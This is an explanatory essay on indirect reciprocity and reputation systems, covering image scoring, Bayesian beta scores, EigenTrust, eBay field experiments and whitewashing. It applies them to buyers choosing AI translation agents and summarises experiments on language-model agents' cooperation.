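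In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each agent a public score that starts at 0, rises by one when the agent helps, and falls by one when it refuses. Each agent helps only recipients whose score is at or above its own cut-off. In one simulation, 100 agents with random cut-offs had an average of 2.5 interactions each. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. After 166 generations, every agent had a cut-off of 0, so they all helped newcomers and any agent that had helped at least as often as it had refused.

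This didn't last once the researchers let a few offspring differ from their parents. When nearly all agents have a good score, those that help everyone do as well as those that check scores first, so the unconditional helpers become more common by chance. Defectors, which never help, then exploit them and multiply until stricter agents drive the defectors out and the cycle starts again.

Nowak and Sigmund also found that cooperation requires

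q > c/b,

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Roughly, a refusal saves the donor c, but costs it b later if the next donor knows about it. Zhu and colleagues derive a matching condition for a game in which everyone sees every action and agents alternate between giving and receiving. Help can then continue indefinitely if d ≥ c/b, where d measures how much agents value the next round. If only the two parties see what the donor did, nobody has a selfish reason to help.

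In a market, the translator's reward for a good reputation is another order, on which it could earn 4 honestly or 9 by cheating. In the table above, even a provider with an almost endless supply of future orders stays honest only if more than 5/9 of buyers check. The ratio c/b, which is about 0.31 because honest work costs the translator 5 more than cheating and is worth 16 to the buyer, would be the wrong threshold here because the translator's reward is not a gift worth 16.

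The condition also depends on how the model represents reputation. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and actions vary by degree, and missing observations mainly affect how the population settles, not whether cooperation is stable.

### Refusing a defector without losing one's good name

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. Suppose an agent with a score of 0 meets a known defector. Refusing saves it 0.1, but its score falls to −1, and the next donor may refuse it help worth 1. It does better to help the defector. If every agent reasons this way, defectors lose nothing by defecting. An agent's score also falls when it means to help but fails by accident. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later theoretical studies which found that image scoring can't keep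 cooperation stable once such errors occur.

A marketplace would make the same mistake if it counted every refused job against a translator, because it would punish translators for turning away a buyer known for reversing payments.

Rules based on standing avoid this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. The table shows how a donor's reputation changes under image scoring and two such rules.

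| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient with a good name | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient with a good name | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a recipient with a bad name | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a recipient with a bad name | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They considered rules that base a donor's new reputation on its action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own earlier reputation. That gives eight possible situations, and a rule can assign a good or bad reputation in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign reputations. Eight norms, each combining a way of assigning reputations with a rule for when to help, kept cooperation stable. Researchers call them the leading eight, which include simple standing and stern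 judging. Under all eight, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differ mainly in how they treat agents that already have a bad reputation.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority that records everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. Without such an authority, observers form their own opinions and sometimes misread what they see.

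A single mistake about an agent's reputation can set off a series of disagreements. Suppose agent A wrongly believes that B has a bad reputation and refuses to help it. Everyone else thinks well of B, so they conclude that A has wronged a good agent. If another agent later refuses to help A, some observers will think the refusal is justified and others won't.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated this in populations of 50 agents. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each bystander saw an interaction with probability 0.9, and 5% of observations were wrong. Each of the leading eight strategies competed with agents that always helped and agents that never did, and agents could imitate others that had higher payoffs.

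Four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, accounted for less than 1% of play. Under these four norms, a bad agent is judged good for refusing to help another bad agent, so defectors can earn a good reputation just by refusing each other. In a mixed population, between 31% and 50% of defectors looked good to agents who followed these norms. Stern judging also ended up assigning reputations at random. A fifth norm survived, but only because its followers treated everyone as bad, so they never helped anyone. Two more accounted for less than a third of play. Only consistent standing did well, at 89% of play, and even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

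An agent can respond to unreliable news by ignoring it. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players did this. A buyer that ignores such news can still rely on its own experience of a provider, but the provider's d then covers only that buyer's orders.

A marketplace that publishes one verdict per job removes the disagreement, but everyone then shares its mistakes. These mistakes do more harm when agents cannot recover from them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three agents that can contribute to a common pool. Under some norms, an agent with a bad reputation can hardly regain a good one when most of the others have bad reputations too. If observers also mistakenly blame good conduct much more often than they mistakenly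 excuse bad conduct, the population can pass a tipping point, after which nearly everyone has a bad reputation and few contribute. Occasional undeserved praise helps a population escape this state, but also makes defectors harder to spot.

### Which norm do language models apply?

Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. They called the actions X and Y so that a word like "defect" wouldn't suggest the answer. When the prompt contained only the rules, the players' reputations and the judged player's action, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever reputations the other players had. This is close to image scoring. The models probably learned this norm in training, since the prompt didn't supply one.

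The researchers then added background, either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or a request for a norm that would resist free riders. This made the models more willing to approve of withholding from players with bad reputations. But the most robust norms in Wei and colleagues' calculations require a good player to withhold if even one of the other two has a bad reputation, and the models approved of this in only a minority of cases. A marketplace that used such a model as its judge would have to write the norm into the instructions and check that the model applied it.

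### Four ways to support cooperation

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They had every possible combination of the models play four games, and prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The trust game is closest to the translation job. An investor decides whether to invest, and a second player decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the second player shares, both earn 10. If the second player keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, both earn 4. A second player that is caught keeping everything and never shares again would gain 10 once but lose 6 in each later round, so sharing is worthwhile if d ≥ 10/16, or 0.625. The researchers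 set d at 0.8.

They compared one-off games with four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent actions. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator, which follows a published plan and takes into account who else has done so.
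- **Contracts.** Players can agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

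| Arrangement | Average payoff | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's actions) | 0.32 | not available |
| Reputation (fuller version) | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation at d = 0.8, but reputation fell far short. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as one would expect. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record didn't help. In a further test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation was higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

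Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the fuller history did more harm than good, and suggest a parallel with people, who often judge reputations by simpler rules. But the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, so this is only weak evidence against showing buyers the fuller history.

Contracts did best because they change the payoffs directly. In the translation job, the provider could agree to pay back 6 if the text was worthless. Its profit from cheating would then fall from 9 to 3, less than the 4 it earns honestly, so honesty would pay even in a single job. But the experiment's software tracked each player's actions and made the payments automatically. A real buyer would need someone to judge the text and enforce the refund. Mediation likewise depends on a mediator that follows its published plan. Of the three, only repetition needs no outside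 enforcement.

The models cooperated without being prompted to be kind. GPT-5.2 reviewed their reasoning and found that they most often justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what would be an equilibrium. They may have learned much of this reasoning in training. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this could be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. The simulation only changed how common each model was, so the near-perfect scores in the last column don't mean that any model learned to cooperate.

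### Gossip

Earlier research had not settled whether selfish AI agents would cooperate with strangers because of reputation alone. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied how cooperation evolves among language-model agents. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agents in that study had central access to information about one another's interactions and played games with a fixed end, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. Any cooperation in such a game must come from something other than correctly calculated self-interest, such as habits learned in training.

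Zhu and colleagues removed the central record. In their donation game, no pair meets more than once, and only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then sends a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers tested eight models, five times each, in a game without a fixed end.

| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
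|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The results for the bottom three models varied widely between runs. The scores also imply that each agent decided only four times whether to help, so the experiment shows how agents act when they expect a long future, but not whether cooperation would last that long.

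When the agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, as the theory predicts. Some of the chat models went on helping. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but a buyer might prefer a translator that behaves this way. Cooperation also generally rose as the researchers made future rewards count for more, especially among the reasoning models. The reasoning models therefore responded to incentives roughly as the formulas predict for a selfish agent, so they may stop being honest with a buyer once they expect no further business.

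The researchers gave each agent a selfish goal, asked it to reflect on how to pursue it, and supplied five tones that already ranked praise above blame. When they replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after they explained the code, several models cooperated less than they had with the messages. So the agents' shared language of praise and blame came from the researchers and the models' training, and the agents had not developed it on their own.

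It is unclear why reputation worked so much better here than in CoopEval. Zhu and colleagues' agents received a witness's judgement in words, while CoopEval's agents saw only a list of recent actions. The games, the models and the value of d also differed. CoopEval averaged its results over mixed groups, while Zhu and colleagues reported each model separately. Testing both kinds of record in the same game would help explain the difference.

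### Learning what a good name is worth

Language models learn about reputation from their training text, before any experiment begins. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network that started with no information about what a rating meant. They trained it only to maximise its own earnings in a donation game. In each round, a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient rates the donor from 0 to 1.

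This is hard to learn because the reward for a gift is indirect. The gift affects the recipient's rating of the donor, and that rating affects how much a third agent gives the donor, but the learner sees only the eventual income. Four standard learning methods failed on the tasks that required telling partners apart. They settled on fixed responses, such as giving almost nothing to anyone.

Lin and colleagues' method first models how each of the other agents gives and rates, using only the learner's past interactions with them. It then uses those models to calculate how a small change in the learner's gifts or ratings would affect its income, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. In their main test, one of the other agents gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high, and another never gave anything. The learner worked out whom to help and how to rate them, and earned about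 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation.

The learner reached 79% when each pair met only once in an episode, so that it could benefit only through its reputation. It still gave more to some agents than to others, but it rated everyone the same. Honest rating costs no money in this game, but the learner gained too little from it to learn to do it. A marketplace whose buyers rarely return may likewise struggle to get useful reviews from them.

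Lin and colleagues did not tell the learner what a good reputation was or that it should seek one. But they programmed the other agents with fixed rules for giving and rating, so the learner discovered an existing norm rather than creating one. They also cite 2021 research in which learning agents with public reputations began to cooperate only after the researchers added agents with a fixed strategy or gave the learners an extra reward.

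## Turning past dealings into a score and a decision

A buyer with one manual to translate can't train a neural network on every provider it meets, so it needs a simpler way to turn a provider's record into p, its trust in the promise. It can then compare p with its threshold of 0.625. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) takes such a method from standard statistics.

### From a record to a score

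Suppose a provider keeps each promise with a fixed probability that the buyer doesn't know, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After r kept promises and s broken ones, some values fit the record better than others. The weight of each value x is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ˢ, a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. Its average is the provider's score:

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

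Every record starts with one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one. Without them, a provider that had made one promise and kept it would score 1, as if it could never fail.

| Kept | Broken | Score | Buyer's average gain from hiring (16 × score − 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | −4.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.833 | 3.33 |

Jøsang and Ismail also allow fractions, so a reviewer could count a translation with one bad chapter as 0.8 kept and 0.2 broken.

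### The newcomer's first job

A newcomer scores 0.5, so no buyer with a threshold of 0.625 will hire it, and without a job it can't improve its score. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. One kept promise would lift the newcomer above the threshold, but the first buyer would lose 2 on average to find out whether it is any good.

A buyer with several manuals may still gain by trying the newcomer, because it can stop at the first failure and give later jobs only to a provider that has done well so far. With this approach, it would lose 0.30 on average over four manuals but gain 0.37 over five. If every buyer on a marketplace needs just one manual, nobody gains by going first. The marketplace could then pay part of the fee for a newcomer's first job, since later buyers will benefit from the result. It could also hold the fee until a reviewer has approved the work, which lowers the buyer's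 threshold to one third, so a newcomer at 0.5 qualifies.

If newcomers on a marketplace keep 80% of their promises, a buyer can start each of them at 0.8 instead of 0.5 by replacing the imaginary pair of one kept and one broken promise with 1.6 kept promises and 0.4 broken ones. But a high starting score attracts providers that cheat and return under a new name, so some systems start everyone at zero.

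### Equal scores, unequal evidence

Providers with very different records can have the same score.

| Kept | Broken | Score | Chance that the true rate is below 0.625 | Score after one more broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.833 | 9.5% | 0.714 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.833 | 4.3% | 0.769 |
| 49 | 9 | 0.833 | under 0.1% | 0.820 |

A buyer that cares only about its average gain can treat the three providers alike when the job is a single manual. But it needs to know how much evidence each score is based on if it wants to sign a year-long contract, combine the score with other reports, or decide how seriously to take the next failure. A marketplace should therefore show the two counts beside the score.

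The score is also a weaker standard than the earlier test for deployed agents. A provider's score passes the product manual's threshold after one kept promise and the safety manual's after six, whereas the test requires seven and 22. The score requires fewer because it only has to show that hiring the provider is profitable on average. That is reasonable when a failure costs 10, but the exporter should use the stricter test when a bad translation could injure someone.

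### Forgetting old jobs

The formula gives a job from three years ago as much weight as yesterday's, although the provider may have changed its model since then. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the buyer multiplies both old counts by λ. At λ = 0.9, a new result counts as 1, falling to 0.9 after one more job and about 0.35 after ten.

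The table shows how this changes the score of a provider that keeps 25 promises and then starts breaking them.

| λ | Highest score any provider can reach | Broken promises in a row before the score falls below 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | just under 1 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Forgetting exposes a decline sooner, but it also discards good evidence. At λ = 0.8, the counts never add up to more than five jobs, so even a perfect provider can't reach the 0.87 that the safety manual requires. Old offences fade too, so each one does the provider less harm. And since the counts shrink only when a new result arrives, a provider that does nothing for a year keeps its score. A buyer that worries about this could reduce the counts every month instead.

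If a firm announces that it has replaced its model, a buyer should start a separate accuracy record for the new version instead of gradually discounting the old results. The firm's record of paying refunds is still relevant. Liu attaches reputation to the owner and not to the individual agents, which the owner can replace at any time. This makes sense for honesty, because the owner decides whether to honour a contract, but accuracy depends more on the model.

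### One score for each kind of promise

Pooling different kinds of promise in one score can reverse a decision. Suppose a provider has met all 40 of its deadlines, but reviewers have checked only eight of its translations and found five accurate. Its pooled record is 45 promises kept out of 48, which gives a score of 46/50, or 0.92, high enough for the safety manual. Its score for accuracy alone is 6/10, or 0.6, too low even for the product manual.

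If the buyer needs a translation that is both punctual and accurate, and lateness and inaccuracy are unrelated, it can multiply the two scores to get 0.976 × 0.6 = 0.59. Bergstra and Burgess describe other ways to combine promises, such as a weighted average for a buyer that cares more about some promises than others.

Separate scores make cold starts more common, because a translator with 200 good product manuals goes back to 0.5 when it takes on its first legal contract. Bergstra and Burgess would let the buyer use the other record as an initial estimate, though they admit it is easy to question whether this is rational. It seems sensible to give the other record a little weight when the jobs need similar skills. A record of translating product manuals well is some evidence that the translator can write good legal German, but a record of punctuality isn't.

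### Using other agents' reports

Most buyers have no record of their own dealings with a given provider, so they have to ask others. If the reports are honest and independent, Jøsang and Ismail add the counts. For example, if one buyer reports three kept promises and another reports six kept and one broken, the combined record is nine kept and one broken.

When the buyer isn't sure of a witness, it can shrink the witness's counts before adding them. Suppose the witness has given m accurate reports in the past and n inaccurate ones, and now reports r kept promises and s broken ones. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, the buyer adds

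2mr/D kept promises and 2ms/D broken ones, where D = (n + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2m.

The table applies this to a witness who reports nine kept promises and one broken one.

| Witness's past reports | Kept promises the buyer adds | Broken promises the buyer adds | Provider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accurate, 0 inaccurate | 8.9 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 8 accurate, 0 inaccurate | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 2 accurate, 2 inaccurate | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
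| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A report from a stranger therefore has no effect, and a doubtful report moves the score only slightly away from 0.5. Multiplying the buyer's trust in the witness by the trust the witness reports would work less well. Bergstra and Burgess mention this option, though they stress that nothing obliges the buyer to use it. If the buyer trusts the witness at 0.5 and the witness reports 0.833, the product is 0.42, so a favorable report from a doubtful witness would give the provider a lower score than no report.

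Jøsang and Ismail's system discounts a witness's report according to the witness's general reputation. But a firm that translates well may still lie about its competitors. A buyer should instead count how often the witness's earlier reports agreed with what the buyer later found. This won't expose every invented report, since a witness can tell the truth until it has a reason to lie.

Truthful witnesses can still mislead a buyer if they all report the same job. Suppose a client tells two other firms about one good translation, and all three recommend the provider. The buyer counts three kept promises and arrives at a score of 0.8 instead of 0.667. The error can grow if firms pass on scores that already include each other's reports. Jøsang and Ismail assume that no report counts twice, but their formula treats a repeated report as a new one. To prevent double counting, each witness should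 report only the jobs it paid for and label each one, and the buyer should count each label once.

### EigenTrust

A buyer can rate witnesses only if it has dealt with them, which is rare in a large network. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina addressed this problem in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They studied file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and some files were fake. They assumed that agents which provide good files probably also give honest ratings, so the ratings of trusted agents should count for more.

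Each agent first subtracts its bad experiences with every other agent from its good ones. It replaces negative results with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that it distributes exactly one unit of trust. Take three translation agents that sometimes subcontract to one another:

| Rater | Good minus bad jobs | How the rater divides its trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 for B, 1 for C | 0.75 to B, 0.25 to C |
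| B | 2 for A, 2 for C | 0.5 to A, 0.5 to C |
| C | 4 for A, −3 for B | 1 to A, 0 to B |

All three agents start with a score of one third. In each round, an agent's new score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the current scores of the agents that give it:

A = 0.5B + C

B = 0.75A

C = 0.25A + 0.5B

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
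| After two rounds | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| After three rounds | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Final scores | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

Mathematicians call the final list an eigenvector, which gives the method its name. The scores are also the shares of time a visitor would spend at each agent in the long run if it picked each next stop according to the current agent's ratings. It would spend 42% of its time at A. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The agents can do the calculation without a central server if several others compute each agent's score and take a majority vote.

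A buyer can't compare these scores with 0.625, because they are shares of a fixed total, not probabilities. If all three agents became twice as reliable, their scores might not change. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that C's bad experience with B counts the same as no experience. Subtracting bad jobs from good ones also loses information. An agent with three good jobs and no bad ones gets 3, and so does one with 30 good and 27 bad, although their beta scores would be 0.8 and 0.53. EigenTrust can therefore help a buyer decide which provider to consider first, but the buyer still needs a count of kept and broken promises to decide whether to hire it.

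The full algorithm also gives a fixed share of trust to a few agents the designers consider reliable, such as the network's first members. This limits what a group of agents can gain by praising one another, but it also gives the designers influence over the ranking. If they reserve 20% of the trust for C, the final scores become 0.39 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.37 for C, so C overtakes B even though no agent has behaved differently.

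Newcomers have a score of zero in this system, so they would never be chosen if everyone picked the agent with the highest score. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated that rule, one agent ended up serving almost every request it could answer. They also tried choosing agents with a probability proportional to their scores and reserving 10% of choices for agents with a score of zero. The busiest agent in a network of 20 then handled 8% of requests. A failed download does little harm, since the user can try another source. Reserving choices for newcomers would cost more in translation, where buyers lose an average of 2 on a newcomer and gain 3.33 on a provider with a score of 0.833. Giving every tenth job to a newcomer instead of that provider would cost buyers about 0.53 per job, averaged over all jobs.

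### Community trust and arbitrary choices

Bergstra and Burgess define a similar measure, community trust. Each agent rates how likely the others are to keep one type of promise, and ratings from trusted agents again count for more. But agents don't have to share out a fixed amount of trust, so one that rates everybody at 1 has five times the influence of an equally trusted agent that rates everybody at 0.2.

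In one example, eight agents rate one another's promises to pay bills. Agent 8 comes out as the most trustworthy, largely because agent 6 rates it highly. Agents 1 to 5 score zero because nobody rated them. They are suppliers and never promised to pay anybody. A buyer that mistook these zeros for bad records would avoid five suppliers for no reason.

Bergstra and Burgess conclude that trust is fundamentally ad hoc. They find nothing in the evidence that settles what starting value an agent should choose, how much its own experience should count relative to other agents' reports, or whether it should forgive a single failure. A probability also doesn't show how many observations it is based on, so an agent that receives only the number 0.8 has to guess how much weight to give it.

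Passing on counts instead of probabilities removes that last guess, and the starting value matters less as the record grows. Three buyers might start a provider at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a weight of two imaginary jobs. After nine kept promises and one broken one, their scores are 0.77, 0.83 and 0.88, and only the most optimistic buyer would give it the safety manual. After 90 kept and 10 broken, the scores are 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, and all three would. The argument is strongest for short records, but it also holds for long ones if buyers forget. At λ = 0.9 the evidence never counts for more than ten jobs, so the starting value always matters.

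### Letting authority grow with the record

A buyer can try a newcomer on a small job instead of refusing it or trusting it with the whole manual. It could offer six pages for a fee of 1. If good work on those pages is worth 1.6 and the newcomer has an even chance of doing it, the buyer loses 0.2 on average. If the pages are good, the newcomer's score rises to 0.667 and the buyer can expect to gain 0.67 on its next full manual. Even though this happens only half the time, one more manual is enough for the expected gain to cover the trial's expected loss.

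A provider that skips the work on a six-page trial saves only 0.5, compared with 5 on a whole manual, so one that plans to cheat would do the trial properly and wait for the larger order. Small jobs are better evidence of competence than of honesty. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, which makes it harder to build a record on trivial ones. But if a six-page trial counts as a tenth of a job, an honest newcomer needs seven of them before its score passes 0.625.

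How much trust a task requires also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues argue that work which is easy to verify needs little trust in whoever does it, while work that is hard to check needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They also want tighter controls on actions that nobody can undo. An exporter can correct a manual on its website within minutes, but not 10,000 printed copies that it has already packed with the product. It could combine these considerations in a scale like this one:

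| Accuracy record | Score | Largest order at one time | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | Six pages | Every page |
| 3 kept | 0.80 | One product manual | Ten random pages |
| 12 kept, 1 broken | 0.87 | Three product manuals | Ten random pages of each |
| 30 kept, 1 broken | 0.94 | One safety manual | Every page before printing |

The exporter can treat its own purchasing agent the same way, starting with a spending limit of 50 and raising it towards 500. Each grant expires, so the exporter can base the next limit on the latest record.

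However good the provider's score, its expected later profits still limit the size of a safe order. If those profits come to 36, the provider won't cheat on seven manuals at once, which would gain it an extra 35, but it will cheat on eight, which would gain it 40. The limit applies only to work the exporter has paid for and not yet received, so the exporter could safely order 20 manuals one after another.

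Graduated authority also corrects a weakness of using a single threshold. A provider with 49 kept promises and 9 broken ones could break 19 more in a row and still score above the 0.625 threshold. If buyers check only the threshold, the provider loses nothing by its next breach. Suppose the exporter instead cuts a provider from three manuals per order to one for the next two orders after any breach. The provider then loses 16 in profit, while cheating on all three manuals brings only 15, so it earns more by staying honest if it can count on those two orders. An honest provider that fails by accident also loses 16, but it keeps its client.

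### AgentReputation

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) combines many of these ideas in a design for marketplaces where AI agents write and check software. After each job, the system would record who did what, how a verifier checked it, how strong that check was, and the result. Each agent would have a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. A policy engine would use the relevant card to choose an agent, decide what data and tools it may use, set the deposit it must pay, and order stricter checks when there is little evidence. The detailed records would sit in ordinary storage, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each on a blockchain so that no operator could change them undetected.

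Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, but only ten security tasks, all checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 30 security tasks with a success rate of 85%, checked by experts. A single overall score would rank the first agent higher. Chishti and colleagues' system would leave out the debugging record and rank the newer agent higher because its security work was subject to stronger checks.

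That preference depends on how much a scan counts relative to an expert review. Chishti and colleagues rank the types of check from weak to strong but leave measuring them to future research. Suppose the debugger passed all ten scans. If a scan counted as much as an expert review, the debugger's beta score for security would be 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the newer agent. The newer agent scores higher only if a scan counts for less than about 0.38 of a review. Choosing the better of two agents also doesn't show that either is good enough. An auditor that fails 15% of the time may be too risky for a program that handles $10 million, and the client might do better to hire a second auditor as well.

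For newcomers, the paper proposes higher deposits, isolated practice tasks or demonstrations, but does not say how to balance them. It presents a concept and an invented scenario and reports no implementation or test, so we do not yet know how well the system would work.

### What a good name earned on eBay

Reputation systems for people have a longer history. By the early 2000s, at least 15 studies had compared the reputations of sellers on the auction site eBay with their sales. Most found that sellers with better reputations got higher prices, but this may be partly because experienced sellers write better descriptions and answer questions faster. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised experiment to separate the effect of reputation from these other differences.

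One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards. His eBay score, the number of users who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively, was above 2,000. He created seven new seller accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. The researchers chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell through a new account. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with the same information and starting price, and gave every buyer the same service. The researchers dropped two pairs because he had accidentally given the lots within each pair different starting prices.

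Swanson's own account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more, though the effect was significant in a test that looked only for a higher price. It is also based on human bidders buying inexpensive postcards. Programs may not reward a good record in the same way, as the language models in CoopEval showed.

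A premium of 8.1% implies only a small discount for new eBay sellers, which may have been about right. eBay sellers received negative feedback on only about 1% of transactions. Even allowing for the half of buyers who left no feedback, a new seller was probably much more reliable than a score of 0.5 would suggest. At that score, a buyer would expect to receive nothing half the time and would bid far less.

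In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, saying that the item was not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots through new accounts with and without complaints. Resnick and colleagues found that the complaints had no effect on what buyers would pay. With so few pairs, they could have missed a modest effect. Buyers may also have overlooked the complaints, because the auction page showed only the net score and they had to click to see more. Earlier eBay data showed that such complaints helped predict later problems. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by those with a clean record led to neutral or negative feedback, compared with 2.5% for those with one previous blemish.

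## Preventing agents from escaping a bad record

Swanson was able to create seven new eBay accounts for his experiment. A dishonest dealer could likewise open a new account after every complaint, leaving the bad record with the old name. Researchers call this whitewashing. A seller can also keep a good name until someone trusts it with a very large order, then take the money and leave. And a firm can replace the model behind its agent, change the agent's instructions or sell the agent to another firm while the agent keeps its name and good record, so buyers rely on a record that no longer describes the agent they are hiring.

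### What a new name has to cost

Suppose buyers pay 10 in advance to any translation agent without a bad record. A provider that cheats every client and changes its name after each job earns 9 per job, while an honest one earns 4. Cheating is therefore more profitable unless each new name costs at least 5.

A provider can always start again as a newcomer, so the score that buyers give newcomers also limits how much a bad record can hurt it. Under the beta formula, a newcomer starts at 0.5, while a provider with one kept promise and three broken ones scores 0.33 and would do better to start again. An established provider has more to lose when buyers treat newcomers worse.

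For example, buyers could pay newcomers only 6 per manual, the cost of honest work, for their first n jobs. A provider that cheats as soon as it qualifies for the full fee, then returns as a newcomer, makes a profit of 9 once every n + 1 jobs. At n = 1, this averages 4.5 per job, more than the 4 that an established honest provider makes. At n = 2, the average falls to 3, so cheating is less profitable than staying honest.

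This ignores discounting. If each job is followed by another with probability d, two jobs without profit deter cheating only if d is at least 0.72, and three only if d is at least 0.62. If d is below 5/9, no number of jobs without profit is enough, because a provider would cheat even if it could never return.

The buyer must also hold the payment of 6 until a reviewer approves the work. If the buyer paid in advance, a provider could send a worthless text, keep 5 and change its name after every job, which is again better than earning 4 honestly.

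The low fee makes newcomers attractive to buyers. Good work earns the buyer 16 − 6 = 10, or 8 after paying 2 for the review, and bad work costs it only the 2. The buyer expects to gain from hiring any newcomer with p above 0.2, so a starting score of 0.5 no longer keeps newcomers out. But each honest newcomer gives up 8 in profit over its first two jobs because buyers can't tell it from a returning cheat.

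### Why honest newcomers pay as well

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community could avoid penalizing honest newcomers. In their model, a large group of players pairs off at random each round. If both players in a pair cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

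If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated without cause in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so nobody would gain by cheating. When players can freely take new names, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

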